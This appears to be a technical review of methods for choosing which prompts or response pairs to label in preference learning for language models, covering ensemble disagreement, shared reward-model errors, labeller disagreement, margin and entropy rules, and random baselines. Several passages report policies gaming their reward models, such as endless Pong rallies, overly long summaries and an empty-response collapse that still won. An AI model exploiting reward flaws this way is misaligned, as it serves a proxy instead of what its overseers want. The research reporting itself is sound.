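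Christiano and colleagues tested their rule by repeating the training with randomly chosen pairs. They averaged five runs with 700 labels each for every robot task and three runs with 5,500 labels each for every game. They call the rule "a crude approximation" and say it made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving count an improvement on about three quarters of the tasks. Some of the apparent gains and losses may be due to chance, because training is noisy and each task had only three or five runs.

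The conditions were also unusually favourable to selection by disagreement. In these comparisons a program supplied the labels and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so apart from ties, no labels were wasted on pairs that labellers would judge differently. The reward models were small networks trained from scratch, so they could develop different errors. Candidate clips took almost no extra compute, because the policy already produced them during training. With a language model, selecting prompts may require generating responses to ten prompts for every one labelled.

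Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Repeating the procedure with fresh responses is therefore important even if pairs are chosen at random.

### No clear gain for language reward models

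Gleave and Irving tried the same idea on language models. Their training data was about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each reward model in the ensemble started from a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. They replaced its final layer with a new random one and then trained the whole network. For each one, they also gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, chosen by coin toss, so that each reward model learned from a different half of the data.

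The selector began with all labels hidden, then repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative, up to 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving compared random choice with three rules: the highest variance between ensemble members, the lowest confidence in the prediction, and Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and takes the item that member gives the highest reward. Over five training runs, none of the rules led to significantly higher accuracy than random choice. The same was true with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries.

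Gleave and Irving could have missed a small gain from active selection. Even when trained on the full dataset, their model agreed with the labellers on only 62% of test pairs (95% confidence interval ±3 points). Guessing gets 50%, so there was little room for any selection rule to outperform the others. They also selected only from existing pairs of summaries, with no way to request new ones, which they acknowledge may understate the benefit of active selection.

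They considered three possible explanations for the failure: the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor, the rule for choosing pairs from those estimates was poor, or all the pairs were about equally informative. To test the estimates, they trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities. Because they knew the exact probability of each label, they could calculate the ensemble's error on every pair.

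Disagreement between ensemble members only weakly predicted which pairs had the largest errors. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, and even the higher figure explains only about 13% of the variation in error. The average predictions were well calibrated, so when the ensemble gave a response a 70% chance of winning, it won about 70% of the time. The ensemble therefore estimated total uncertainty well, but its disagreement was a poor estimate of how much of that uncertainty new labels could remove.

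Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it changes the pretrained model only a little, but this also leaves the members little room to differ. The experiment did not test this conjecture, since the members of every ensemble had a common start.

Eisenstein and colleagues later tested the part about similarity. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older open language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, and for summaries the standard deviation of their accuracy was under one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose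 different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices, which means they shared errors.

The obvious remedy is therefore a more diverse ensemble, built from several pretraining runs or, at lower cost, from several public base models. Eisenstein and colleagues used their ensembles to train policies and rank responses, not to choose what to label. Their results support the diagnosis but leave open whether a diverse ensemble would beat random selection. The members of every ensemble they tested, including the diverse ones, also shared some faults, and policies trained on the ensembles' scores exploited them, for instance by writing overly long summaries or using formulaic answer formats.

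### Errors that all the reward models share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal shared faults of this kind. In the simplest version of their argument, the score that reward model $j$ gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$ has four parts:

$$r_j(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_j(x)+c(x,y)+u_j(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the quality the developer wants to measure, and $b_j$ is an offset that model $j$ applies to every response to the prompt. The error $c$ is common to all the models, such as a bias toward long answers learned from the same labels, and $u_j$ is an error specific to model $j$.

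Disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance of the $J$ scores from their mean. Subtracting the mean removes everything that the models have in common:

$$r_j-\bar r=(b_j-\bar b)+(u_j-\bar u).$$

Quality has gone, and so has the shared error. If the models have equal offsets and their individual errors are independent with equal variance, then

$$\mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean score})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

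Averaging over more reward models reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the error they share. Suppose four models score factual questions and requests for poems. On the factual questions, the shared error has a variance of 1 and the individual errors have a variance of 0.1, so the expected disagreement is 0.075 and the mean score has an error variance of 1.025. On the poem requests, there is no shared error and the individual errors have a variance of 1, so the expected disagreement is 0.75 and the mean score has an error variance of 0.25. Selecting by disagreement would send the poem requests to the labellers because disagreement is ten times higher on them, although the mean score's error variance is about four times higher on the factual questions.

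Unequal offsets between reward models would increase the disagreement in their raw scores without changing any ranking. Comparing probabilities, as in the procedure above, removes the effect of the offsets but not the shared error.

No formula can recover the models' shared error from their scores alone. Suppose two reward models give a response 4.5 and 3.5. Its true quality may be 4, with individual errors of +0.5 and −0.5, or it may be 1, with the same individual errors and a shared error of +3. Afrin and Shihab prove the general case. Adding any amount to a response's quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, along with every statistic computed from them. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, or an assumption about how the errors arise, can distinguish the possibilities.

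How much this matters depends on how much of their error the reward models share. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models from three model families reduced error only about as well as 1.5 independent ones would have. That figure is probably too low, because they measured error against another reward model, and noise in that model's scores can't be distinguished from an error that all four models share.

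One proposed correction for a noisy yardstick is to use two. The method computes each reward model's error relative to each yardstick, then takes the covariance of the two results. If the yardsticks' own errors are independent, they average out. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, a single noisy yardstick gave an estimate of 1.626, while a pair gave 0.623. Suitable yardsticks are harder to find in practice. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems, where exact answers were also available. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, which means the two models tended to rank responses in opposite orders and are of little use as yardsticks there.

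For preference learning, the most practical outside evidence is human labels on randomly drawn prompts. If the reward models share an error that affects 5% of the pool, 1,000 random prompts will include about 50 affected cases, while the prompts where the models disagree most may include none. This is a good reason to spend part of any labelling budget on random prompts. Labelling them won't reveal the error if the labellers have the same bias as the reward models, for instance because the models learned it from them.

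### A small test of selecting prompts by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips, and Gleave and Irving chose pairs of summaries, each with its own source text. An exploratory experiment in the appendix of Afrin and Shihab's paper comes closer to selecting prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with DPO in three rounds. For each prompt, they sampled responses from the current policy, put the scores of several reward models on a common scale, measured how much the scores for each response disagreed, and averaged this disagreement across the responses. They compared training on the prompts with the highest average disagreement to training on the same number of random prompts.

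Afrin and Shihab repeated the comparison with three random seeds and scored the final policies on 120 new prompts, using a reward model not used in training. Selection by disagreement scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, a mean advantage of 0.023 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069. An exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25, the lowest it can produce with three seeds, so even a large and consistent advantage would not have been statistically significant. They conclude that the experiment neither establishes a benefit nor rules out an important one.

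The design also limits what a larger version of the experiment could show. The preference labels came from the ensemble's average score rather than from people, so they added no information beyond the reward models' own scores. That average is also likely to be least reliable on the prompts where the models disagree most, unless most of their errors are shared. The experiment therefore tests whether such prompts are useful for DPO with automatic labels, not whether they are good prompts to send to people for labelling.

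It is also unclear whether disagreement caused the small advantage. Prompts with high disagreement may simply be longer or harder, or lead to larger updates. Afrin and Shihab list controls that would match the random prompts on response length, initial reward and update size, but they ran only the comparison with unmatched random prompts.

### When the labellers themselves are divided

In theory, selecting prompts by ensemble disagreement avoids questions on which people are evenly split, because every reward model learns to predict 0.5, but this takes many labels. Suppose labellers are evenly divided between short and long replies to requests for advice, and the dataset has only six such pairs so far. The long reply won four and the short reply won two. If each reward model trains on a random half, one may get three wins for long replies, and another may get two wins for short replies and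 one for long. The two models will disagree, just as they would on a question with a clear answer that they had not learned yet. With 6,000 pairs, both halves would be close to even and the disagreement should fade. Until then, the selector keeps requesting labels for a question that has no single answer.

Labellers often disagree about which of two responses is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets of response pairs. In MultiPref, which has four labellers for each of about 10,000 pairs, labellers preferred different responses on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five labellers for each of about 12,000 pairs, the share was 24%. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference.

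The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people had disagreed. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift had one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Ambiguous prompts accounted for about a fifth of cases in each dataset. Factual errors and broken outputs, where there might be a right answer, appeared in only 14% and 24% respectively. Some other cases concerned whether and how an assistant should refuse a request. A pair could have more than one cause.

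Standard reward models don't reflect disagreement among labellers. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict labellers' combined helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when labellers agreed on a winner and 1.22 points when they were divided. The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify contested pairs. Across several reward models, including two large public ones, this test did slightly worse than chance.

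A reward model that trains on contested prompts can therefore learn one group's view as if it were everyone's. If one person labels each prompt and the labelling team has similar tastes, the disagreement won't appear in the data. Majority voting makes the problem worse. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer of two replies. If one person from a representative group chooses, the longer reply wins 60% of the time. It wins 68% of the time if a panel of five votes, and nearly always if the panel is very large.

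Even with a perfectly calibrated reward model, reinforcement learning can produce a policy that rarely gives the reply a minority prefers. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41 in the Bradley-Terry model. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the initial odds of the longer reply by $e^{0.41/0.1}$, or about 58. If the policy initially gave each reply half the time, it would now give the long one 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer the short one.

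Selecting prompts on which reward models disagree may increase the share of contested prompts in the training data, and with it the influence of whoever labels them. The size of this effect is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement among people and didn't check whether ensembles disagree on the same pairs. Gleave and Irving's results suggest it could be substantial. They found that label randomness varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty that more labels could remove. They blame this for the failure of their rule based on low confidence.

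A developer can find prompts on which people disagree by asking several people to label each selected item. If the reward models disagree but the labellers agree, the models haven't learned the preference, and training on the labels will help. If the labellers are also split, collecting more votes won't resolve the disagreement. Small panels give only a rough indication of how divided people are. Three people drawn from a population split 60 to 40 agree unanimously 28% of the time, and five people do so 9% of the time. A panel of five from a population split 90 to 10 includes at least one dissenter 41% of the time. Collecting five labels on one prompt also uses budget that could have covered one label on each of four other prompts.

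Zhang and colleagues offer a cheaper method. They train a reward model on every individual label to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution means people are likely to disagree. One version predicted preferences as accurately as the standard models. Given one pair of responses that annotators disagreed about and one that they agreed about, it identified the contested pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Another version reached 65% on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences. A selector could use such a model to lower the priority of prompts that are probably contested, but at these rates it would also discard many useful ones.

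Some contested prompts are worth keeping because they concern choices that a developer has to make anyway, such as whether the assistant should refuse a borderline request or ask what an ambiguous one means. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often settle these cases with a fixed policy, such as refusing if any user thinks the model should. Disagreement between reward models can help find these cases, but the labels should then follow the developer's written rule rather than the labeller's own taste.

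## Picking prompts for labelling by the policy's uncertainty or by experimental design

Selecting prompts by disagreement requires several reward models, but other methods need only one model. Some use the policy's uncertainty. Others come from experimental design, the branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to take, and calculate how much a new label would narrow down the reward model's parameters.

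### Entropy and the implicit reward margin

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed a selection method for DPO, which has no separate reward model. The full version alternates between labelling and training:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts from the pool at random.
2. Estimate the entropy of the policy's responses to each prompt, and keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
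3. Sample two responses to each remaining prompt from the current policy.
4. Compare the rewards that DPO implicitly assigns to the two responses, and keep the 128 pairs with the largest difference.
5. Get labels for those pairs, and retrain the policy from its starting weights on all the labels so far.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. The method estimates it from $N=8$ sampled responses:

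$$H(x)\approx-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi(y_n\mid x).$$

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so prompts with long responses tend to have higher entropy. A prompt can also have high entropy because it has many good answers. The policy may generate hundreds of different names for a cat, but labelling them would improve the policy little if people like most of the names equally.

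The second score is the margin $m=|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from DPO's loss.

Muldrew and colleagues choose the pairs with the largest margin $m$, on which the policy is most confident about the ranking. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule as the opposite, choosing pairs with low confidence. Each prompt has only one pair at this stage, so choosing a pair also chooses its prompt.

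The preference for large margins is surprising, because the Fisher information of a label is highest when the two responses are tied. The argument for large margins comes from DPO's gradient, which weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The weight is 0.5 for a tied pair. For a pair with a margin of 2, it is 0.88 if the label contradicts the policy's ranking and 0.12 if it agrees. Pairs that the policy confidently misranks therefore cause large updates, and Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find more of them by selecting for large margins.

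Without labels, the selector can't separate confident mistakes from confident correct rankings. If the policy is wrong on a share $e$ of pairs with a margin of 2, their average weight is $0.12+0.76e$, which exceeds a tie's weight of 0.5 only if $e$ is more than one half. The same threshold applies at every nonzero margin, so large-margin pairs have a higher average weight than ties only if the policy ranks most of them wrongly.

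In the gradient, though, the weight multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which is close to zero if the responses are nearly identical. Such pairs also have almost no margin, so the rule avoids them. That may be part of why the rule works, but Muldrew and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did find that the rule selected many confident mistakes.

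### The gains reported in 2024

Muldrew and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 provided the labels and judged the final policies. The table shows average win rates over nine training runs, measured against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

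| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The margin rule beat random selection by 1 to 6 percentage points. On summaries, it needed 256 labels to reach the win rate that random selection reached with 512. Standard errors were mostly around one point, so the smallest gains could be noise. With only 128 labels, the methods did not clearly differ. The policy is still identical to the reference model when it selects that first batch, so every implicit reward is zero and the margins can't rank anything.

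Selecting prompts by entropy alone did between two points worse and two points better than random selection. Adding entropy to the margin rule helped on reviews but not consistently on summaries, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone, which also requires much less sampling. For summaries, the margin rule required sampling two responses to each of 2,048 prompts to choose 128 pairs, or 32 responses per label, compared with two for random selection. The entropy stage required eight responses to each of 8,192 prompts, or another 512 per label.

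### A case where uniform sampling fails

Das and colleagues argue theoretically against drawing prompts uniformly. They consider a pool of $N$ prompts with two responses each, and a budget of $T$ labels, where $T$ is much smaller than $N$. The true reward is a weighted sum of two features. On all but one prompt, the responses differ only in the first feature. On the remaining prompt, they differ mostly in the second. The difference in true reward between the better and worse response is the same on every prompt.

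A random sample will probably miss the unusual prompt. The labels then carry no information about the second feature, and the fitted reward model puts all its weight on the first. It ranks the responses correctly on the $N-1$ ordinary prompts but incorrectly on the unusual one.

With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time. Das and colleagues set the lead to $\ln(N-1)$, about 9.2 here, so labellers would reject the policy's choice on the unusual prompt 9,999 times out of 10,000. The loss on that prompt stays the same as the budget grows, as long as the budget stays far below the size of the pool. They call this a constant suboptimality gap.

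The gap is large because it measures the loss on the single worst prompt. Averaged over the whole pool, the loss is less than 0.001, so the gap doesn't matter to a developer who cares about average quality. The argument matters more if the unusual prompt represents a rare but serious kind of request, such as a question about a drug overdose.

### Choosing labels by the features they cover

Das and colleagues' method, Active Preference Optimization, looks for comparisons about which the existing labels reveal little. The uncertainty score of a pair with feature difference $z$ is

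$$b=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)\,z_iz_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the labels collected so far, $s_i$ is the reward model's predicted probability for label $i$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $H$ invertible. Apart from $\lambda I$, the matrix $H$ is the total Fisher information of those labels. The score is high when a pair differs in features that earlier comparisons did not cover. In the example with one unusual prompt, the rule would choose that prompt for either the first or the second label.

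Das and colleagues prove that under this rule the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of labels. Their main proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They extend it to some non-linear reward models. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is at least 4 and can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. Gemma-2B has 2,048 features in its last layer, so even with $\kappa = 4$, this expression falls below 1 only after about 17 million labels. Real performance may be much better, but the bound doesn't help in choosing a realistic number of labels.

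The tested version is simpler. It scores ready-made response pairs, chooses a whole batch at once and leaves out the factor $s_i(1-s_i)$. Without that factor, the scores depend only on the features, so a developer could work out the full selection order before collecting any labels. The scores also stay the same while the selector fills a batch, so a batch can contain many versions of the same comparison.

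In Das and colleagues' film-review experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled 5,000 pairs. A GPT-2 reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen actively, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. They then trained a policy using a reward model that had learned from 10% of the pairs, also chosen actively. It beat the policy trained using the best reward model from random selection 60% of the time.

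In their second experiment, Das and colleagues used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with another reward model serving as the true reward. With 2,000 labels for each method, the active policy again won 60% of comparisons. But they had deliberately raised the share of close pairs, those with a reward difference between −1 and 1, from 43% in the source data to 56% in the training set. They say random selection is more likely to do badly under these conditions, so the gain might be smaller on an ordinary pool.

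### The objection to classical design criteria

Active Preference Optimization is close to G-optimal design, a classical criterion that reduces the largest uncertainty about any single comparison. Another criterion, D-optimal design, reduces the overall uncertainty about the parameters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *TOWARDS OPTIMALITY IN ACTIVE PREFERENCE LEARNING*, object that both consider only the width of the confidence intervals and ignore where they lie. For example, an interval of 1 to 5 for the reward difference is wide but already shows which response is better, while a narrower interval of −0.3 to 0.7 does not, because it includes zero.

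Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from half the width of its confidence interval. The result, which they call the remaining uncertainty, is positive only if the interval includes zero. Four invented pairs show how this differs from other rules:

| Estimated difference | Confidence interval | Remaining uncertainty | Rule that picks this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 to 5 | −3 | Largest margin (Muldrew and colleagues) |
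| 3 | 1 to 5 | −1 | Widest interval (Das and colleagues) |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | Largest remaining uncertainty (Zhao and Jun) |
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | Smallest margin (ordinary uncertainty sampling) |

To show how much labelling their rule can save, Zhao and Jun consider $d$ unrelated comparisons. The true difference between the two responses is 1 in every comparison except one, where it is a small $\varepsilon$. The number of labels needed to find the better response in a pair is proportional to one over the squared difference. A rule based only on interval widths spreads labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, and the total is proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

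Half of those 200 labels go to the one close pair, where choosing the wrong response would lose only 0.1 in reward. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the close pair would need about 10,000 labels to avoid a loss of 0.01. If a pair is exactly tied, no number of labels can determine which response is better, and Zhao and Jun's theory excludes this case. Zhao and Jun reply to a related concern that a reward model should rank all the responses correctly, including those that aren't the best. This aim is reasonable, but labels on close pairs are also the most sensitive to bias.

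Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on the Anthropic dialogue data. They computed features with a frozen Gemma 2 model and trained only a linear reward head, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 random splits of the data, their rule consistently gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than Active Preference Optimization, D-optimal design, random selection and two other active rules. D-optimal design did well early but then levelled off, while ordinary uncertainty sampling started slowly but later caught up.

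They also used the reward heads to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models generally gave higher scores to their method's choices than to the other methods' choices, although some confidence intervals for the difference included zero. The gain was smaller over D-optimal design than over some of the other methods.

These results apply to reward models with fixed features, the case the theory covers. Gleave and Irving trained whole networks and found no significant gain from active selection, though they used different rules. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy on their reward models, so they don't show how much the improved accuracy would help one. In a further test on synthetic data, their other, more elaborate algorithm beat all five alternatives, but with 10,048 and 20,000 labels on only 100 pairs, and few developers would pay for at least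 100 labels per pair.

### Random selection holds up in online DPO

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RANDOM IS HARD TO BEAT*, tested Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage method, including its preference for large margins, on newer models. They used online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for labelling as it trains. The random baseline used the same prompt pool, starting model and training budget.

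The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, each with 10,000 examples. The policies were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judges that labelled the responses included DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, one built for safety; and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Oh and colleagues trained each combination three times and measured how often the judge that labelled the data preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's. They also measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether the policy had lost general ability.

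Their full results contain 27 comparisons between random and active selection, and random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them. It led in six of 12 comparisons on harmlessness, five of six on helpfulness and six of nine on instruction following. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The results for Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5 judges were less noisy. Policies trained on random pairs beat their starting model 53% to 58% of the time, while those trained on actively selected pairs did so 49% to 52% of the time, which on average is barely an improvement.

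Each cycle of selection and training on an H200 GPU took 180.93 seconds with the active method, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection. The extra time went into generating and scoring candidate responses.

Oh and colleagues found one possible advantage of active selection. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with Beaver as judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection but barely changed under active selection. With DeBERTa as judge, it fell by 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 under active selection. The standard deviations under random selection were about 15 points, so the average drops probably come from one or two runs that collapsed rather than a steady decline.

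Their other results make this advantage less convincing. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 comparisons under random selection and in three under active selection. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B had a drop this large under random selection when trained for harmlessness, but under active selection when trained for instruction following. With three runs per setting, a few unlucky runs could explain the difference between the methods.

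The collapses also show why win rates need a second check. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as judge, the policy's responses became shorter until it returned an empty response to all 16 sampled prompts, yet its win rate was above 70%.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with no more than 7 billion parameters. The current policy generated all the candidate responses, after it had learned to imitate good answers from the same dataset. The researchers suggest that random pairs are already informative under these conditions, so a selector has little room to improve on them.

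Oh and colleagues also had plenty of labels. The reported batch size and number of steps imply at least 10,000 labelled pairs per run, drawn from a pool of about 10,000 prompts, whereas Muldrew and colleagues never used more than 768 pairs. Active selection is most useful when the budget covers only a small part of the pool, and Oh and colleagues' experiments don't rule out a gain in that case.

### Two later results that favour active selection

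Xu and colleagues' method, CoAct, supplements a small number of expert labels with labels from the policy. CoAct samples eight solutions to a problem from the policy and counts how often each final answer occurs. If one answer is common, CoAct treats it as correct. An expert labels the problems without a common answer, as well as some that have one but are unlike the problems the policy has already solved correctly. The policy also writes new problems modelled on those it got right.

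Xu and colleagues compared CoAct with random selection and with the entropy and margin rules, using 300 expert labels in each of four rounds. GPT-5 acted as the expert and had access to the correct answers. The table gives final accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (competition maths) and WebInstruct (physics).

| Model | Benchmark | Start | Random | Entropy and margin | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
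| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama3-8B | MATH | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | WebInstruct | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | WebInstruct | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

The entropy and margin rules together beat random selection by an average of 3.3 points, and by more than eight points for Qwen3-4B on WebInstruct. This is the best evidence here that active selection can help models newer than GPT-2 and Pythia. But the results table doesn't show how much results varied between runs, and Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether their margin rule chose the largest or the smallest margins.

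CoAct did better still, but mostly because it trained on more data. When Xu and colleagues removed the policy's own labels and the new problems, Llama3-8B reached 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct. These scores were lower than those of the entropy and margin rules on all three benchmarks, but higher than those of random selection on GSM8K and WebInstruct.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) presents a method that chooses which responses to label, not which prompts. It collects candidate responses to every prompt from 30 open models, uses a small ensemble to estimate their rewards and the uncertainty of those estimates, and has a language model label one pair per prompt. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of other methods with as little as one sixth of the annotated data. All the methods compared use the same prompts, so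 the results don't show which prompts to label.

Melikidze and colleagues' results are still relevant to the choice between large and small margins, because their two new selection rules are both designed to find pairs with a large difference in quality, and these outperformed rules from earlier work. One rule draws plausible rewards at random from the ensemble's estimates and pairs a response that scores highest with one that scores lowest. The other picks the pair in which one response has the best chance of beating the other under optimistic assumptions. Thirty different models also produce a much wider range of responses than a single policy, so a selector has more to choose from than in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

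### When active labelling is likely to pay

Active selection is most likely to be worthwhile when labels are expensive. If each cycle in Oh and colleagues' experiments labelled 64 pairs, the size of their training batch, active selection added about 2.7 seconds of GPU time per label. At an assumed price of $4 an hour, that costs about a third of a cent, which is a lot compared with a label from a small reward model but almost nothing compared with one from a doctor. When labels are expensive, the value of selection therefore depends mainly on whether it reduces the number needed.

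Nobody has tested these selection methods with experts who label prompts on request. Muldrew et al., Xu et al. and Melikidze et al. used language models as labellers, Das et al. used a classifier and a reward model, and Zhao and Jun used an existing preference dataset. Experts such as doctors may disagree with one another or get tired in ways that these experiments don't capture.

Selection may also be more useful when the starting model is weak, because a weak model has more to learn from each label. Muldrew and colleagues found gains with models under a billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain with larger ones, but the two studies also used very different budgets. Xu and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, and its results are mixed. On GSM8K, the entropy and margin rules gained 4.8 points over random selection with the weaker Llama3-8B and only 1.0 with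 Qwen3-4B, which was already close to the maximum. On WebInstruct, the gain was larger with Qwen3-4B, at 8.4 points compared with 5.3 for Llama3-8B. A model's room for improvement on the task may matter more than its general strength.

Selection should also help when the pool contains many redundant prompts. If 9,500 of 10,000 prompts are variations on a few common requests, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten of the other 500. Das and colleagues' proof covers an extreme version of this case, but none of these studies tested whether the benefit changes with the amount of redundancy in a real pool.

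Redundancy also affects which selection rule to use. Entropy and margin scores are computed for each prompt separately, so a hundred versions of one question can all get high scores. Active Preference Optimization avoids this if it updates its scores after every choice. Its simplified version can do so before the labels arrive because it needs only the features. Removing near-duplicates from the pool and then drawing prompts at random takes less compute. None of these experiments included that baseline, so a developer who tries active selection should also run it.

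## Picking prompts by the level or spread of reward-model scores

Prompts that ask for a wedding speech or advice about a colleague have no success rate to filter by, because no verifier can check the responses. A reward model can still score several of the policy's responses to each prompt, and developers can then choose prompts by the average or spread of those scores. Studies of these rules disagree about which prompts to keep, partly because they define "difficult" differently.

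### The mean score as a measure of difficulty

The simplest rule samples $N$ responses to a prompt and averages their scores:

$$D(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r(x,y_i).$$

In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as difficult if its responses have a low average reward-model score, and test whether such prompts are good training data for DPO. In self-play here, the policy writes both responses in a pair and a reward model picks the winner, so no human labels are needed.

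They scored ten responses to each of about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of varied requests. For training, they sampled five responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They then compared the quarter of prompts with the lowest mean scores to three random samples of the same size from the other prompts. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language-model judge compares a policy's answers with reference answers to the same 805 questions. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

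| Policy | Before training | Trained on hardest quarter | Trained on easier prompts (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Difficult prompts improved all three policies, but they helped the first two less than easier prompts did. Xiao and colleagues attribute the small gap between difficult and easier prompts for Llama to its greater capacity. The Tülu and Llama policies share an 8-billion-parameter base model, so capacity can't mean size here. The Tülu policy had only learned to imitate written answers, while the Llama policy had already gone through preference training, which may be why it could learn more from difficult prompts.

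Removing difficult prompts from the full pool also helped. Without the hardest 30%, Tülu's win rate rose from 34.4% to 36.9%, while removing a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%. Mistral's rose from 29.2% to 31.0% without the hardest half. These gains are probably overestimates, because these two cut-offs are the ones that did best on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark used to measure them. On Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of demanding user questions, the gains were only 0.6 and 0.5 points. Even so, the policies did at least as well with much less training data.

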